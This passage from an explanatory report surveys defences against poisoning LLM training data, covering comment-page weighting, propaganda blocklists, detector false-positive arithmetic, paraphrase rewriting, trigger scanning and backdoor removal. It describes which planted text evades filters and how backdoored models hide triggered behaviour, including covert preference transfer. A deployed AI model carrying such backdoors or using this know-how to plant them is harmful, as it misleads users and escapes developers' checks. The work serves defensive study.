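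A builder could also give less weight to pages that anyone can write on. Suppose a dataset has 100 planted comments about a product and 100 ordinary passages, 80 of which are on pages that only their owners can edit. Half of the text about the product is then planted. If the builder samples the open pages at a tenth of the normal rate, about 10 planted comments and 82 ordinary passages remain, and the planted share falls to 11%. The same sampling would reduce 250 comments meant to plant a backdoor to about 25, well below the 100 documents that failed to plant one in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But the weight applies to the whole page, so the builder would also lose nine in ten articles with an open comment form.

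Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing captures of the same page over time and treating the page as riskier if new comments have appeared. This requires at least two captures, and Common Crawl doesn't return to every page. The method also misses comments posted before the first capture and flags every page with an active discussion. Similar comments suddenly appearing on thousands of unrelated pages would be a much better warning than a new comment on one page.

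The developers of website software could reduce the problem before any crawler arrives by changing default settings, which dataset builders can't do themselves. WordPress accounts for 79% of the pages where Graf and colleagues found a form that anyone could use without an account, and the default settings in their test installation allowed anonymous comments. Requiring an account by default would close many of these forms, at least on new sites, but would also discourage honest visitors.

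### Blocking known sources

Removing comments doesn't stop people who publish their own pages, such as the operators of the Pravda network. The simplest defence against them is a blocklist. Curation pipelines already use blocklists for spam and adult sites, so adding the domains of a known propaganda network takes almost no extra work. One entry would have removed all of the roughly 40,000 English-language Pravda pages that DFRLab found in Common Crawl.

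Someone has to find the domains before developers can filter them out. DFRLab was able to audit the archive because anyone can search its index through a cloud service and the company CheckFirst maintains a public dashboard of the network's output. DFRLab recommends that developers run similar audits before training. It is most worried about small developers and those who release open models, because it thinks they are more likely to rely on public crawls and less likely to filter them carefully.

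DFRLab considers blocking a clear solution, but it only works for campaigns that somebody has already exposed. A network can move to new domains, and other sites can copy or paraphrase its articles. A builder also can't block all of Reddit just because marketers post there. For state media and openly sponsored sites, someone has to decide what counts as propaganda, and the builder's own politics may influence that decision. Nobody has trained a model with and without the blocked pages to measure the benefit.

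### Looking for false or unusual text

Checking a document's claims against trusted sources could catch false text wherever it appears, if reference works cover the subject well, as they do capitals and drug doses. It works badly in a data void, because no trusted source discusses the 13 imaginary laboratories in Armenia. If the builder drops every claim that a trusted source doesn't confirm, most of the brake article goes too. A planted preference is even harder to catch, because a statement that one car is more comfortable than another may not be false.

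The data filters tested in published work mostly look for text that is unusual rather than false. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 ordinary maths exercises and tried three anomaly detectors in several configurations. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, and the best missed most of them. The poisoned examples were well written and on topic, so they contained nothing unusual to detect.

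In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found no filter that worked consistently, even after making the defender's job much easier. They told a language model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to general questions. They then removed every answer with a detectable reference to the target. Other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still came to favour the target. They tried 11 defences on at least some of the datasets. In one, a language model judged the answers after reading a full description of the attack, and in another, a model paraphrased every answer.

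This attack is a poor fit for the open web. The main experiments used fine-tuning data that consisted entirely of poisoned answers, and success depended on the poisoned share of the data, not the number of examples. An outsider can't easily supply a large share of a web corpus. The result matters more to developers who train on text written by someone else's model.

### What a 1% false-positive rate means

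Even a good detector has trouble with a corpus in which almost everything is clean. Suppose it runs on a billion documents that include 250 poisoned ones. It flags all 250, but it also flags 1% of the clean documents by mistake. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged document is really poisoned:

P(poisoned | flagged) = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Here r is the recall (the share of poisoned documents that the detector flags), f is the false-positive rate, and π is the poisoned share of the corpus. With r = 1, this comes to

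250 / (250 + 10,000,000) ≈ 0.000025

or about one in 40,000. One person reading a flagged document every minute would need 83 working years to get through them all. The next table shows how the result changes with the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | Clean documents flagged | Flagged documents for each poisoned one |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4% | 54 million | 216,000 |
| 1% | 10 million | 40,000 |
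| 0.01% | 100,000 | 401 |
| 0.000025% | 250 | 2 |

*TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for poisoned collections of pictures and text. Across 19 test collections, it caught 98.4% of the poison on average, with a false-positive rate of 5.4%. Filtering by CLIP score, the usual method for image captions, caught only 36.5%.

So a detector like this can hardly prove that somebody has attacked a corpus. But a builder who only wants a clean corpus doesn't need proof and can delete everything the detector flags. At a 1% false-positive rate, this removes 1% of the clean documents, far less than curation already removes. The loss is more serious if the false positives fall mostly on one language or one kind of writing.

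For automatic deletion, recall matters more. To get n documents past a detector with recall r, an attacker has to place about

n / (1 − r)

documents where it will see them. With 99% recall, 250 becomes 25,000. At Graf and colleagues' inclusion probability, the attacker would have to try about 19 million web pages instead of 190,000. That is a real obstacle for somebody posting comments, but a much smaller one for a network that publishes millions of articles a year. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need near-perfect recall because so little poison is enough.

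The calculation also assumes that the attacker's text is as easy to detect as the text in the tests. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) reviewed 21 published evaluations of filters that screen retrieved pages for poison. Eight used poison with a cue that made it easy to spot, such as the user's question repeated word for word. Twelve gave no false-positive rate for the threshold the filter would use in practice, so readers can't do a calculation like the one above for those evaluations. The paper's own detector failed once an attacker knew about it.

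### Why rewriting keeps a well-phrased falsehood

Some builders have a language model rewrite web pages in better prose before training, which also changes any text planted in them. To test how much planted text survives rewriting, Graf and colleagues planted several kinds in documents that had passed all the filters, cut each document into pieces of at most 225 words, and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase every piece in the style of Wikipedia.

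| Planted text | Documents in which it survived |
|---|---|
| A question repeated word for word | 1.0% |
| A trigger followed by random characters | 1.2% |
| A trigger attached to a harmful question and answer | 6.7% |
| The harmful answer itself | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company is better than its rival | 65.3% |

A paraphrase should change the wording and keep the meaning. Random characters have no meaning, so the rewriting model drops them. The claim that Citroen makes more comfortable cars than Renault is part of the document's meaning, so a good paraphrase keeps it. The instruction didn't include checking whether claims were true. A builder could add that, but the model would then have the same trouble with data voids and opinions as any other fact-checker.

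Rewriting may still weaken a claim that survives it. Only 34.3% of the documents kept both the claim and its question-and-answer form, and that form may help a preference survive instruction tuning. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, labelled questions and answers still had an effect of 2.2 percentage points after tuning and unlabelled ones had none, though the difference could be noise.

Rewriting a corpus could also make its falsehoods more convincing. It can turn a clumsy comment into encyclopaedic prose, which quality classifiers tend to prefer, and remove the style that marked the comment as a stranger's opinion. Models can use such marks to separate reliable texts from unreliable ones, at least in the artificial dataset in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. Nobody has tested whether rewriting a corpus makes models believe more of its errors.

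The rewriting model may also introduce bias. Draganov and colleagues showed that a model told to favour something can pass the preference on through text that never mentions it. If one model rewrites a whole corpus, any preferences it has could affect every document. The models in that study had explicit instructions to favour something, however, so an ordinary rewriter may do much less harm.

Rewriting a full corpus also takes a lot of computation. One the size of FineWeb would need about 50 billion calls to a language model at 300 tokens each. Rewriting works best against artificial strings, which simpler rules might also catch. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the more effective kind of poison stated the planted rule in ordinary prose. They didn't test rewriting, but a faithful paraphrase would probably preserve much of that poison.

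### Searching a finished model for a trigger

If poisoned data gets through, ordinary tests may not reveal it. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. The benchmarks don't contain the trigger, and the tester doesn't know what it is.

Trying every possible trigger is impractical unless the trigger is very short. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000 one-token triggers but 10¹⁵ three-token ones. A tester who could check a million a second would need about 32 years to try all the three-token triggers, and would still have to recognise the planted behaviour when it appeared. A trigger can also be a subject or a writing style instead of a fixed string.

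The US intelligence agencies' research organisation, IARPA, spent several years on this problem. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast and works best on small models when clean ones are available for comparison, but the oddities get lost in large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to an input that causes it. It was arguably more successful, but it takes far more computation. The report concludes that the range of possible text inputs makes traditional detection infeasible for large language models.

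The programme also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that a model picks up from accidental patterns in its data. If nearly every photograph of a cow shows grass, for example, the model may rely on the grass to recognise the cow. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted backdoor. Finding one with a scanner therefore doesn't show that anybody attacked the model, and neither would finding an association that came from search spam.

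Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that narrows the search for triggers by using the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the text that poisoned them. The scanner prompts a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then looks for strings that have unusual effects on the model's attention and make its output much less varied. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, which makes the search easier. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports that it was effective with few false alarms, but the announcement gives no rates.

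The scanner needs access to the model's weights and works best when the trigger always produces the same output. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that when the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models. Memorised text may also be hard to find when the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor.

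*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) made the largest comparison, with about 800 backdoored models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. It assumed that the defender knows which behaviour to worry about but not the trigger. Three methods that used gradients to search for a trigger never found it and instead produced strings that made the models misbehave in general. Trying about 24,000 random tokens one at a time ranked the true trigger first in 14 of 28 cases. But the researchers had added the trigger to the list, and a real defender could easily leave it out, so would do worse.

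In some cases the trigger didn't stand out even though it was on the list. One model gave the planted answer to 97% of the random tokens, so ranking the trigger first didn't distinguish it from them. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to mislead is suspicious anyway, and a developer might decide not to release it.

One kind of backdoor in their collection made models write negatively about a named person whenever that person came up. A propagandist or a rival company might want something close to this. It needs no special word, so a search for odd tokens won't reveal it. A tester can find it by asking the model about the right person, but it is hard to know which of the world's people, companies and wars to ask about. Draganov and colleagues had similar trouble with their audits, which sometimes detected a hidden preference but did worse when it depended on a password.

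In most of these experiments, researchers added the backdoors by fine-tuning, often on data with a far higher share of poisoned examples than a web corpus would contain. In the experiments by Hughes and colleagues, the share was between 1% and 10%. A scanner that works on such models may fail on a model that learned its backdoor from 250 poisoned documents among billions.

### Removing what the search finds

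Reese and colleagues say that completely removing a backdoor without damaging the model is an unsolved problem. Current methods can reduce a backdoor's effect but can't guarantee that nothing remains.

Hughes and colleagues tried removing parts of their models, hoping that a backdoor would occupy fewer of them than general knowledge does. Removing half of the attention heads cut the success rate of a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests from about 21% to 10%, and the models kept about three quarters of their score on a general exam. Removal worked less well against a backdoor that made answers negative. Removing half of the parts lowered its success rate from 46% to about 26%, but the exam score also fell, from 58% to 44%. After the researchers removed 90%, the models scored no better than chance on the exam, yet the backdoor worked 61% to 81% of the time.

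Further training on clean text can weaken planted behaviour, but unevenly. In one of Souly and colleagues' comparisons, the backdoor that faded faster at first was later the stronger of the two. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports better removal with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations during training and teaches it to behave well anyway. The method doesn't require knowing the trigger, but as with other methods, the developer can't be sure that it worked.

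Training a new model from scratch is the surest remedy and the most expensive. It only helps if the builder first finds and removes the poisoned documents, since retraining on the same corpus would probably reintroduce the behaviour. Before retraining, the builder also needs to have in place the hashes and less predictable snapshots that protect particular sources.

Developers can also limit what a poisoned model can do. For agents that run commands, Hu and colleagues recommend isolating the program, giving it few permissions and asking a person to approve risky actions. These safeguards apply to the action itself, so they work even if developers don't know the trigger. They can't do much about a chatbot that recommends the wrong car, because the harmful answer looks normal.

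### Trusted sources and small languages

A builder who used only sources with editors would avoid much of this, but would probably end up with a worse model. Wikipedia supplies just 0.067% of the documents in the Olmo team's corpus, so even ten times as many well-edited documents would replace less than 1% of it. The builder would also lose hobbyist sites, forums and most everyday writing. Larger amounts of noisy data can beat smaller amounts of clean data, as Jia and colleagues found with image captions.

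The problem is greater in languages with little text. Graf and colleagues warn that an attacker can more easily saturate the web in such a language, and giving less weight to open pages may not help there. The earlier example had 100 planted comments and 100 ordinary passages. If all the ordinary passages were also on pages that anyone can write on, sampling those pages at a tenth of the normal rate would leave 10 of each. The planted share would still be half, and the builder would have lost 90% of the scarce ordinary text.

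Small languages are more exposed to attempts to change the facts and preferences a model learns, but not much more exposed to backdoors, which need about as many planted documents in a small corpus as in a large one. Careful human review would be most useful in these languages, and it is also more practical there because there is less to read. At one document a minute, one person would need about eight working years to review a million documents and more than 8,000 to review a billion.

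### Whether to publish the corpus

Outsiders can help check training data only if they can see it. DFRLab found Pravda's growth because Common Crawl is public, and other researchers were able to look for tarpit pages and leaked exam questions because several corpora are open. OpenAI's data isn't public, so the best evidence of gambling spam in it is indirect and comes from a list of tokens.

Publication also helps attackers. Graf and colleagues point out that open projects reveal their sources and filters, so anyone can test a text against them before posting it. They tried this and found no significant advantage, but they changed only the wording of the comments. An attacker could also use published data to choose which pages to target, and nobody has measured how much that would help.

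On present evidence, publishing a corpus helps auditors more than attackers. Auditors have already used open data to find real problems, while the one direct test of whether it helps attackers found little advantage. Secrecy wouldn't give full protection, since Souly and colleagues' attack works without knowledge of the filters once the text is in the corpus, and crawlers collect public pages for both open and closed models. A builder worried about attackers could publish the corpus but keep the rules of its poison detectors private. Auditors could still search for planted text, though they couldn't check how well those detectors work.

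The large developers reveal little about their own defences against planted web text. Microsoft recommends "defense in depth", which includes securing how models are built, testing them before release and monitoring them in use. It also scans some of the models it hosts for malware. It calls its backdoor scanner one component among several and doesn't describe how it screens pretraining text. Anthropic researchers helped write the papers by Souly and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues. Hu and colleagues argue that developers of agents should treat the origin of their pretraining data as a security matter, but they don't describe how Anthropic filters its own corpus.
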